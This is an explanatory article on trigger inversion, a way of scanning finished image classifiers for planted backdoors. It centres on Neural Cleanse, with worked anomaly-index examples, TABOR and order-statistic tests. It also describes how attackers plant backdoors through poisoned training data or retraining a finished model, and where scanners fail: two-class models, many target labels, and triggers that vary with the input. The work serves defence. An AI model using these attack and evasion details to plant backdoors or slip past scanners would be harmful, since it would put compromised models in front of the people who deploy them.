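# Trigger inversion: finding backdoors in image classifiers by reconstructing the trigger

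## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what does trigger inversion try to recover?

Trigger inversion is a method for checking whether a finished image classifier contains a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody hid in the model during or after training and that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The person checking doesn't know the trigger or whether one exists, so the method tries to reconstruct one from the model. For each label, it uses optimisation to search for a small change that makes the model give that label to every image. Security researchers developed the idea soon after the first backdoor attacks of 2017, and it is still used. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on backdoor detection, lists trigger inversion and statistical analysis of a model's weights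 as the two methods the programme settled on.

An image classifier turns a fixed number of pixel values into one score per class. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high enters as 3,072 numbers, three colour intensities for each of its 1,024 pixels. These pass through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The last layer produces the class scores, called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities without changing their order. A classifier for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard test in this field, turns the 3,072 numbers into 43 logits, one for each kind of road sign. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class has the highest logit for as many labelled examples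 as possible.

Suppose somebody has trained a traffic-sign classifier to label any sign "speed limit" when the image has a white square of 4×4 pixels in the bottom right corner. Without the square, the classifier still recognizes a stop sign as a stop sign. The white square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. The square covers 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, about 1.6%. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained almost exactly this model in *Neural Cleanse*, the work that gave trigger inversion its usual form, but they picked the target label at random. Their model assigned the target label to 97.40% of the test images with the square. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 96.51%, against 96.83% for a clean model of the same design, a gap too small to be a reason to reject the model.

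### Two ways of planting a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a user who pays an outside company to train a model and accepts it if its accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The company stamps the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, changes their labels to suit the attack, adds them to the training set and trains the network as usual. The network learns to classify clean images by their content and to give triggered images the attacker's labels. Gu and his co-authors first tried this on handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel, for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Poisoned images making up 10% of the training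 set were enough. In a variant that relabelled each triggered digit as the next one, the team found filters in the network's first layer that served only to recognise the trigger.

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a finished model without any training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues did this to a public face-recognition network, using a method that later work calls the Trojan Attack. They chose an outline for the trigger, such as a logo, and a neuron in a middle layer with large incoming weights, which suggested that changes to the input could easily alter its value. They then used gradient descent on the pixels inside the outline to find colours that gave this neuron a very high value, in one case raising it from 0 to 107. Since they had no training photographs, they made substitutes by adjusting an average face for each person until the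 network recognised that person with confidence. Finally, they retrained only the layers after the chosen neuron, using each substitute image once without the trigger and with its own label, and once with the trigger and the target label. With the logo outline, accuracy on the original data fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the trigger worked on 95.5% of the original images and on all of the images from outside that dataset. Their timings for the face model add up to about 87 hours on a laptop, nearly all of it spent making the substitute faces.

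Attackers can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the software libraries used for training, leaving poisoned images on the web for others to collect, or flipping bits in the memory of a deployed model (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*). Trigger inversion works without knowledge of how the backdoor was planted, because it examines only the resulting model.

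### What the defender has, and the three tasks

Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to run and modify the model. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call a defence white-box if it can read the weights and the activity of individual neurons, and black-box if it has access only to inputs and outputs. Standard trigger inversion is white-box because its search uses gradients through the network. The defender has no poisoned data. The attacker kept the stamped images, so the defender can't use methods that search a training set for unusual examples, and the backdoor is built so that clean images never activate it.

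Wang and colleagues also assume that most labels are free of backdoors, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has little reason to plant many in one model. A method that looks for one odd label depends on this, since it needs normal labels for comparison. But no technical limit stops an attacker from targeting every label. The digit-shifting network in *BadNets* made every class the target of some other class, and the trigger still worked on more than 99% of images.

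The defender then faces three tasks:

- decide whether the model contains a backdoor;
- name the target label;
- reconstruct the trigger.

A scanner can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. It can correctly flag a model as backdoored but name the wrong label, or name the right label but return a pattern that looks nothing like the attacker's. Trigger inversion takes the tasks in reverse order. It first builds a candidate trigger for every label, which in Neural Cleanse is the smallest one that makes the model classify the clean images as that label. It then compares the candidates and uses the comparison to decide whether the model is backdoored.

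The search may succeed because a small change is enough to trigger the backdoor. In the running example, repainting 16 pixels makes the model classify almost any sign as "speed limit". Nobody has built such a shortcut for the other 42 labels, so the search should have to repaint far more of the image to reach one of them. The method tries to recover a small change that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger, since it cannot know which pixels the attacker drew. This substitute is still useful, for example to filter out triggered inputs or to retrain the model until the pattern stops working.

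### Backdoor triggers and adversarial patterns

Attackers can also cause mistakes in untampered models. An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker computes the alteration for one image, and it generally doesn't work on others. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor into the model.

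The universal adversarial perturbation comes closer to a backdoor trigger. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that one can compute a single faint pattern that makes an ordinary, well-trained classifier misclassify most natural images. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns whose norm was at most 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers about 80% of the time or more, counting any wrong answer. Sending every image to one chosen label is harder, and Gao and colleagues note that backdoor triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. They call the universal pattern a "ghost" backdoor and note that it has to be computed from the model, while an attacker is free to choose a backdoor trigger, such as a white square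 or a sticker.

A universal perturbation can also become a backdoor trigger. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Zhong and others that first computes a universal perturbation on a substitute model and then poisons the training data with it, so that the model learns the faint pattern as a trigger. More important for scanning, whether a pattern is a backdoor trigger depends on the model's history, which the defender cannot see. Finding a small pattern that leads to one label does not prove that anybody planted it. Clean models can contain such patterns, called natural triggers, which cause false alarms.

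### Triggers by kind and by reach

A patch is the plainest kind of trigger. Guo and colleagues describe it with a pattern $v$, which holds colours, and a mask $m$, which is 1 at the pixels the trigger occupies and 0 elsewhere. Their formulas for patches and for blended triggers fit into one line, where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the triggered one, and $i,j$ the position of a pixel:

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = (1-\lambda m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + \lambda m_{ij}\,v_{ij}$$

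With $\lambda = 1$ the pattern completely replaces the pixels under the mask. In the running example $m$ is 1 on the 16 corner pixels and $v$ is white there. With $\lambda$ below 1 the original shows through. This is called a blended trigger, and it may spread over the whole picture. Guo and colleagues report an attack by Chen and others that blended a pair of black-framed glasses into face photographs. Poisoning about one image in 10,000 gave a success rate above 90%. An even fainter trigger changes only the lowest bit of each colour value, one step out of 255, which no viewer would see. On a benchmark of small colour photographs it reached a success rate of 96.6% with 4% of the training data poisoned.

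An attacker can also use a photo filter or a slight warp as the trigger. The operation is the same for every image, but which pixels change, and by how much, depends on the image, so no fixed pattern $v$ can represent the trigger. These are called feature-space triggers because their effect is consistent in the network's internal features. Guo and colleagues report that a warping attack devised by Nguyen and others succeeded almost 100% of the time on four datasets without lowering accuracy on clean images.

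With input-dependent triggers, the pattern itself changes. Gao and colleagues describe work by Salem and others in which a generative network produces many patterns, at different places in the image, that all lead to the same label. In the strictest form, the attacker computes a new pattern from each image, and a pattern copied from one image may not work on another.

Surveys categorize triggers differently. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) separates static from dynamic triggers, while *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) classifies them by whether they exploit the input, the features or the model's parameters. For trigger inversion, the main distinction is whether the search can represent the trigger. A single mask and pattern can reproduce the white square exactly but can only approximate a warp. Consistent with this, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision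 Domain* (2025) rates many classical reverse-engineering tools as effective against reusable patches but weak against triggers that vary with the input.

Backdoors also differ in which classes they affect. A universal backdoor responds to its trigger on images of every class, as in the running example. A source-specific backdoor responds only on images of certain classes, so a sticker might turn stop signs into speed limits but have no effect on a warning sign. The road-sign attack in *BadNets* was designed to be source-specific. Gu and colleagues relabelled only stop signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the sticker, and between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs were classified as speed limits. When they put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the classifier labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. They give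 no figure for warning signs with the sticker, so we don't know how far the effect was limited to stop signs. Gao and colleagues observe that most attacks and defences concern universal backdoors. An inversion method that searches for a trigger that works on images of all classes can miss a trigger that works on only one.

### Measuring attacks and scanners

The attack success rate is the share of images from other classes that a trigger sends to the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, while Gao and colleagues do not specify this in their definition. Including those images makes little difference with 43 classes, but with ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would still score about 10%.

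A scanner's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Testing a scanner therefore requires a collection of trained models, some with planted backdoors and some without. If a scanner flags 90 of 100 backdoored models and 5 of 100 clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%.

Most scanners give each model a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a model is flagged as backdoored. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly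 chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A user cannot choose a threshold from the AUC alone, and none of these rates accounts for how rare backdoors are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor. A scanner with the rates above would flag 9 of them and about 50 of the 990 clean models, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false.

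## How does Neural Cleanse search for a trigger?

Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, name three later scanners that build on its search: ABS, K-Arm and TABOR. The general approach, trigger inversion, has also lasted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds of the US programme, though computationally intensive.

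Wang and colleagues considered other ways to look for a backdoor before settling on a search. Scanning images for triggers is difficult because a trigger can have any shape and may cover only a few pixels in a corner. Looking for odd activity inside the network is also difficult, because researchers don't understand the inner layers well enough to know what counts as odd. In their work on the Trojan Attack, Liu and colleagues had suggested checking whether the model's mistakes on clean images lean towards one label. This consistently failed when Wang's team tried it on their backdoored traffic-sign model.

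### The shortcut argument

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Changing an image's label means moving it across a boundary into another region. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three labels, A, B and C, whose images lie along a line in that order. In a clean model, an image of B has to move some distance to reach A's region, and an image of C has to move further. A backdoor that targets A adds another dimension, the "trigger dimension". The model assigns label A to any image far enough along this dimension, wherever the image sits on the original line. Images of B and C then need only a small change to be labelled A.

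Let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the smallest change that sends every image to label $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for that label. The argument then becomes an inequality:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left half follows almost directly from the definitions. Stamping the trigger on an image sends it to $t$, so the smallest change that does so can't be larger than the trigger. The right half is an empirical claim that sending images to any label that has no backdoor requires a change far larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues give an intuition for this claim and test it by experiment, but they don't prove it, and a clean model with a natural trigger is a counterexample.

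The inequality depends on several assumptions:

- **The trigger is small.** Attackers have a reason to keep it small, since a large patch is easier for people to notice. If it grows to the size of the change that ordinary labels need, the right half fails.
- **The backdoor is universal.** A sticker that works only on stop signs does not bound the change needed to move warning signs, so the left half fails for a search that uses images of all classes.
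- **The model has learned the trigger well.** A trigger that works on 60% of images is not a way of sending every image to $t$.
- **Most labels have no backdoor.** As written, the inequality allows for only one target label, because a second one would make the minimum on the right small as well. The detection procedure tolerates several target labels, but far fewer than half. When Wang and colleagues planted many backdoors in one model, detection broke down once the backdoors targeted more than about 19% to 37% of the labels, depending on the model.

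### The mask and the pattern

To turn this into a calculation, Neural Cleanse needs a way to write down any candidate trigger. It uses a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, and applies them to an image $x$ as follows, where $i,j$ is the position of a pixel and $c$ is the colour channel (red, green or blue):

$$x'_{ijc}=(1-m_{ij})\,x_{ijc}+m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ijc}$$

This is the earlier patch formula, with $\Delta$ in place of $v$ and the colour channels written out. All three channels share one mask value per pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows there.

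The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this objective:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}\,\ell\big(y_t,\,f(x')\big)\;+\;\lambda\,|m|,\qquad |m|=\sum_{i,j}|m_{ij}|$$

Here $X$ is the defender's set of clean images, $f$ is the classifier and $y_t$ is the label being tested. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y_t$. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so a small loss means the model is confident in $y_t$. The number $\lambda$ is the weight on the size of the mask. It is different from the blending strength, also written $\lambda$, in the earlier formula for planted triggers.

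Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger with gradient descent, the method also used to train networks, but it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the mask and the pattern instead. For a traffic-sign image, the search has 4,096 unknowns (1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values). For a face image of 224×224 pixels, it has 200,704.

Wang and colleagues let each value in the mask be any number from 0 to 1, even though a real patch either covers a pixel or doesn't. If the mask held only zeros and ones, there would be more than $10^{34}$ ways to choose 16 pixels out of 1,024, and no gradient to guide the search from one choice to a better one. With continuous values, gradient descent can fade a pixel in or out gradually and keep the change if it helps. The formula still covers the patches in the attacks they studied, since 0 and 1 are allowed values.

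The sum $|m|$, called the L1 norm, measures the size of the trigger. For a mask of zeros and ones, it is the number of replaced pixels, which is 16 for the white square. The sum leaves out the pattern because the pattern's colours have no effect where the mask is 0, and a replaced pixel counts the same whatever its new colour. The L1 norm can guide the search better than a count of non-zero mask values because it falls when a value drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while the count stays the same.

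Fractional mask values make the norm harder to interpret. A mask with 32 pixels at 0.5 has the same norm as one with 16 pixels at 1, and a faint tint of 0.1 over a whole traffic-sign image has a norm of 102. Such values are common. Tao and colleagues ran the search ten times on a clean model and found that a large share of the values lay between 0 and 0.1.

### Balancing success against size

The objective combines the trigger's success with the size of its mask, and no single $\lambda$ balances the two for every label. Suppose that moving images to one label requires a mask of size 60, and that the cross-entropy towards that label is 8 when the images carry no trigger. With $\lambda=0.2$, the mask would add 12 to the objective. An empty mask gives a total of only 8, so the minimum is an empty mask, which changes no labels. With $\lambda=0.0001$, the mask adds only 0.006, so removing unnecessary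 pixels barely lowers the objective. For a backdoored label that requires a mask of size 15, $\lambda=0.2$ would work well, since the penalty would be only 3.

Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the label. The final $\lambda$ may differ between labels, but the labels are comparable because every mask has to meet the same standard of success. Wang and colleagues found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

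In the traffic-sign model, the attacker's own trigger, a white square, worked on 97.40% of the test images, so it would fall short of the 99% standard on that set. The search still found a pattern with a mask norm of 14.71, slightly below the square's 16.

### One label's run

The published code gives the details of the adjustment. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the program file that runs the search for one label, takes a starting mask and pattern from the user and expresses both through the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

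$$m=\tfrac12(\tanh\theta+1),\qquad \Delta=\tfrac{255}{2}(\tanh\phi+1)$$

The search changes $\theta$ and $\phi$, which can take any value, while the mask stays between 0 and 1 and the colours between 0 and 255. Many networks expect shifted or rescaled pixel values, so the code converts their inputs back to ordinary colours, applies the mask and pattern, and converts the result back to the network's range. The pattern therefore always consists of colours a real image could contain.

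The starting mask can't be zero everywhere. The gradient for a pattern value is proportional to the mask value at that pixel, so the search can't improve the colours where the mask is zero. The gradient for $\theta$ is proportional to $m(1-m)$, so a mask value near zero also increases slowly.

Each step processes several batches of 32 clean images. For each batch, the code applies the current trigger, computes the objective with $t$ as the target label for every image, and updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ once. The updates use Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to scale each variable's change. At the end of the step, the code averages the success rate and mask size over the batches.

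With the default settings, $\lambda$ then goes through these stages:

1. It starts at 0, so at first the search tries only to make the model output label $t$, with a trigger of any size.
2. After ten successive steps with a success rate of at least 99%, $\lambda$ takes its starting value, which the user supplies. From here on, the search also tries to shrink the mask.
3. Whenever success stays at 99% or more for ten successive steps, the code multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5, which presses harder on size.
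4. Whenever success stays below 99% for ten successive steps, the code divides $\lambda$ by $1.5^{1.5}$, about 1.84, which lets the mask grow again.

One reduction cancels one and a half increases. (A comment in the file describes the reduction factor as a square root, but the code computes the power 1.5.) The search therefore moves back and forth around the smallest mask that still works. The code saves the smallest mask that has reached 99% so far, together with its pattern, so a later failed attempt to shrink the mask doesn't affect the saved result.

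The run ends when it reaches the user's limit on steps. It ends earlier if $\lambda$ has both risen and fallen since the code switched it on, and the best mask has shrunk by no more than 1% per step for twenty successive steps. The first condition means that the search has tried some values of $\lambda$ that were too low and some that were too high.

If a label never reaches 99% attack success, the code returns the mask from the last step. Since $\lambda$ stayed at 0 for the whole run, nothing pushed that mask to be small, and its norm is a poor estimate of the smallest trigger for the label.

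### The loop over all labels

The defender repeats the run for every label, because any of them could be the target. A traffic-sign model needs 43 runs and produces 43 candidate triggers. The code clears Adam's running averages before each run so that one label's search doesn't influence the next. The whole procedure, with the default settings, is:

```
Input: classifier f, clean images X, labels 1 … N

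For each label t:
    load the starting mask m and pattern Δ; set λ = 0
    Repeat, up to the step limit:
        For each batch of images x in this step:
            x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ
            loss = cross-entropy(t, f(x')) + λ·|m|
            update m and Δ with Adam
        s = share of the step's images that f assigns to t
        If s ≥ 99% and |m| is the smallest so far: save m and Δ
        If s ≥ 99% for 10 steps in a row:
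            if λ = 0, set λ to its starting value
            otherwise multiply λ by 1.5
        If s < 99% for 10 steps in a row: divide λ by 1.84
        If λ has risen and fallen, and the saved mask has
            shrunk by at most 1% per step for 20 steps: stop
    size[t] = |m| of the saved mask

Flag every label whose size is unusually far below the others
```

The last line determines whether the model is backdoored. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index for each label, which is the distance between the label's trigger size and the median across all labels, divided by the typical spread. It treats a label as a target if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, and it treats a model as backdoored if it has at least one target label.

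### The original test

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves by poisoning the training data as in *BadNets*, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger and a randomly chosen target label. These models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). PubFig had only 5,850 training images, so they retrained only the last four layers of an existing 16-layer face-recognition network. The other two models came from Liu and his co-authors, who had used the Trojan Attack to plant backdoors in two copies of a public face-recognition network. The trigger was a square in one copy and a watermark of text and a symbol in the other.

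| Model | Labels | Image size | Share of image covered by trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy, backdoored | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28×28 | 2.0% | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32×32 | 1.6% | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 55×47 | 1.0% | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| PubFig | 65 | 224×224 | 1.1% | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |
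| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 224×224 | 7% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 224×224 | 7% | 97.6% | 71.4% | 77.2% |

For comparison, the team scanned a clean model for each task. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. To save compute on the networks with 2,622 labels, the team ran the full search on only some of the labels.

The sizes of the recovered masks also support the inequality. In every backdoored model, the mask for the target label was smaller than the attacker's trigger and much smaller than the mask for any label without a backdoor. The gap between mask and trigger ranged from 22.79 versus 25 pixels in YouTube Face to 311 versus 3,481 in Trojan Square.

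The method was less exact about which labels were targets. It flagged only the true target in four models, but in Trojan Square it also flagged one label that wasn't a target, and in YouTube Face it flagged 23 of them. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a serious problem, because those labels really are easier to reach than the rest and a user may want to know that. This is reasonable for somebody who plans to repair the model anyway, but it is less helpful to an investigator trying to work out the attacker's goal, who would have 24 suspect labels in YouTube Face instead of one.

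The main experiment searched for triggers using the training images, which a buyer of a finished model may not have. The team therefore repeated it with half of the test images and kept the other half to check the recovered triggers. The backdoored models again scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2. For PubFig, half of the test set was only 325 images, about five for each person.

The experiment was small, however. The two Trojan Attack models share one clean counterpart, so the team scanned only five different clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still clear all five about one time in twenty, and one that catches only 61% of backdoored models would catch six out of six about as often. The results are good evidence that the search can find small, fixed, universal triggers, but they give only a rough idea of the error rates.

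Neural Cleanse also separated clean from backdoored models less well on other networks. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran the published code on four larger architectures, each trained separately on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their triggers were simple patches covering 3.5% of the image, well within what Neural Cleanse should handle. It classified both the clean and the backdoored model correctly in only one of the eight combinations of architecture and dataset.

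## How is one label singled out as suspicious?

The search produces one trigger size per label. No fixed cut-off can separate suspicious sizes from ordinary ones, because the sizes vary with the images, the classes and the network. Among the six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested, the recovered mask for the target label had a norm of 12 in the handwritten-digit model and 574 in the Trojan Watermark model. Neural Cleanse therefore compares each label only with the other labels of the same model.

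### The anomaly index

The comparison uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute it, take the median of all the norms, measure how far each norm lies from that median, and take the median of those distances. If $L_t$ is the norm for label $t$, the anomaly index of that label is

$$\text{index}_t=\frac{|L_t-\operatorname{median}(L)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}},\qquad \text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_t\,|L_t-\operatorname{median}(L)|$$

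The constant 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives one standard deviation. A label with an index of 2 then lies two standard deviations from the median, and fewer than 5% of the values in a normal distribution lie further out.

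Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. Wang and colleagues describe such a label as having a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This percentage is based only on how rarely ordinary values lie so far from the median, while the probability that somebody planted a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

Only small norms count as suspicious, because a backdoor makes a label easy to reach and a large norm means the label is hard to reach. Large norms also come from searches that never reach 99% success. Suppose nine labels have norms from 80 to 120 in steps of five and a tenth has a norm of 200. The tenth label has an index of 5.3, so a test that also flagged large norms would raise a false alarm.

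### An example with ten labels

For example, suppose a model has ten labels whose reconstructed triggers have norms of 16, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median norm is 97.5. The sorted distances from it are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5, 22.5 and 81.5, and their median, the MAD, is 12.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives a typical spread of 18.5. The label with norm 16 has an index of 81.5/18.5, or 4.4, so Neural Cleanse flags it.

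The mean and standard deviation would separate this label less clearly, because its own small norm lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The ten norms have a mean of 91.6 and a standard deviation of 28.0, so the first label is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. Among ten values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. One odd value barely changes the median or the MAD.

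Suppose that the attacker used a larger trigger and the first label's norm is 70. The median and the MAD stay the same, so the cut-off is still 97.5 − 2 × 18.5, or about 60.4. The label's index is 1.5, so Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean, even though the search correctly found that this label is the easiest to reach.

The test also fails if too many labels are targets. If five labels have norms of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24, and the other five have norms from 100 to 120, the median is 62. Every label is far from it, so the MAD is 43.5 and the lowest label has an index of only 0.7. With four targets at 16 to 22 and six clean labels from 95 to 120, the lowest label still has an index of 2.7, but the MAD has grown from 12.5 to 20. In real models the clean labels can be more scattered than these, which helps explain why detection in Wang's experiments failed well before half the labels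 were targets.

### Too many labels

The more labels a classifier has, the more likely it is that at least one clean label falls below the cut-off. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the median. The table assumes that the norms of clean labels are independent and normal, and that their spread is known exactly. Its last column gives the threshold that would keep the chance of any false flag at 5%.

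| Labels | Clean labels expected below the cut-off | Chance of at least one | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 1.0 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | 29 | almost 100% | 3.94 |

Neural Cleanse wrongly tagged 23 labels on the backdoored YouTube Face model, close to the 29 in the table. With the threshold raised to the 3.94 needed, the method would have missed the true target, whose index was 3.91.

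The normal distribution is still a doubtful explanation for the 23. Wang and colleagues found no flagged labels in the clean YouTube Face model, where the same calculation predicts about 29. They also scanned the backdoored model with less computation, running the full search only on the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. That scan wrongly tagged 9 labels, while the target's index barely changed, at 3.92. The number of false tags therefore depends on which labels are compared.

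The assumption is also doubtful in principle. A norm cannot be negative, so the lower tail of the distribution stops at 0, and the highest index a small trigger can reach is the median divided by (1.4826 × MAD). If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, this maximum is below 2, and Neural Cleanse cannot flag any label, even one whose trigger is a single pixel. The norms also aren't independent, because they all come from one network, some classes look alike, and some clean labels have natural triggers.

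Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the norms are distributed asymmetrically, and they cite later statistical work in which the MAD also suits asymmetric distributions. That work supports using the MAD to measure spread, but the percentages still hold only for a normal distribution.

Tests on more clean models have produced false alarms. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, trained 25 clean ten-class models on CIFAR-10 and scanned them with four versions of Neural Cleanse. Each version flagged between 1 and 7 of the 25. The original method requires a trigger to work on 99% of images, but three of these versions required only 80% and the fourth only 50%. Qiu and colleagues ran the published code and got an index above 2 for clean traffic-sign models with two of their four large architectures.

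### Too few labels

It is hard to estimate what is normal when a model has few labels. Xiang and his co-authors point out that if one of a model's $K$ labels is a target, only $K-1$ values from clean labels are left for comparison, or nine in a ten-class model.

With three classes, only two labels remain for comparison, and the result depends mostly on how close their norms are to each other. Norms of 80, 96 and 100 give the label with the smallest norm an index of 2.7, although its trigger is only a little smaller than the others. With norms of 16, 80 and 110, the index is 1.4, although the smallest trigger is a fifth of the size of the next one.

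With two classes, the test cannot work. Norms of 16 and 100 have a median of 58, and each lies 42 away from it, so the MAD is 42 and both labels have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Qiu and colleagues proved that any two unequal norms give this same index, so Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model as clean. Such models are common, for example in medical tests for a disease.

### TABOR's quality score

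One response is to keep the outlier test but give it a better measure than the mask's norm. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, argue that the norm separates planted triggers very poorly from the other patterns that the search returns. Their scanner, which also adds extra terms to the search's objective, gives each recovered trigger the score

$$A=\log\frac{|F|}{d^2}+\log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)}-\log a_{\text{att}}-\log a_{\text{crop}}-\log a_{\text{exp}}$$

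Here $d$ is the width of a square image, and $F$ is 1 at each pixel where the mask times the pattern is above 0, and 0 elsewhere. A low score is suspicious. The terms measure:

- **Size:** $|F|/d^2$ is the share of the image that the trigger covers.
- **Scatter:** $s(F)$ counts the places where a covered pixel sits next to an uncovered one.
- **Success:** $a_{\text{att}}$ is the share of images that the trigger sends to the label.
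- **Obstruction:** $a_{\text{crop}}$ is the model's accuracy on images after the defender blanks out the pixels under the trigger. It falls if the trigger hides the object.
- **Sufficiency:** $a_{\text{exp}}$ is the share of images that go to the label when only the most important pixels remain, which in TABOR are the trigger itself.

Suppose two triggers on a 32×32 image each cover 16 pixels completely, one as a 4×4 square in the corner and the other as 16 isolated dots. Their mask norms are equal, but the square has 8 borders between covered and uncovered pixels and the dots have 64, so the square's score is lower by $\log 8$, about 2.1 using natural logs. If a trigger hides the object so well that $a_{\text{crop}}$ falls to 10%, its score rises by about 2.3.

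The score depends on assumptions about the attacker. TABOR considers only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, because a trigger in the middle could hide the object. A planted trigger that does cover the object, or consists of scattered pixels, gets a worse score than its size alone would give it. As written, $F$ also leaves out pure black pixels, because their product with the mask is 0.

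TABOR reports tests on a small traffic-sign network and a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with triggers of different sizes, shapes and positions. It reports much better detection than Neural Cleanse but credits the score and the extra search terms together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the score alone. TABOR leaves the outlier test unchanged. Qiu's proof applies to any two unequal numbers, so TABOR's version also gives 0.67 for every two-class model.

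### Order statistics

In their 2019 work, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis replaced the outlier test. They were looking for very faint triggers, which an attacker adds to the image's pixel values instead of pasting over them. For every ordered pair of classes $(s,t)$, their search starts from no change and follows the gradient until a single change sends at least 80% of the images of class $s$ to class $t$. A ten-class model therefore gives 90 values, one for each pair, instead of ten.

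The test uses the reciprocal of each change's size, $r_{st}=1/\lVert v_{st}\rVert$, so that unusually small changes become unusually large numbers. It then takes these steps:

1. Set aside the $K-1$ largest reciprocals. If the model has one target label, at most $K-1$ pairs can involve it.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the remaining $(K-1)^2$ values. This curve describes pairs without a backdoor.
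3. Compute the probability $p$ that a clean model would produce a largest reciprocal at least as big as the observed one, $r_{\max}$.

$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

$G(r)$ is the probability under the fitted curve that one clean pair has a reciprocal of at most $r$. Raising it to the power $K(K-1)$ gives the probability that this holds for all pairs, if the pairs are independent. The defender flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05.

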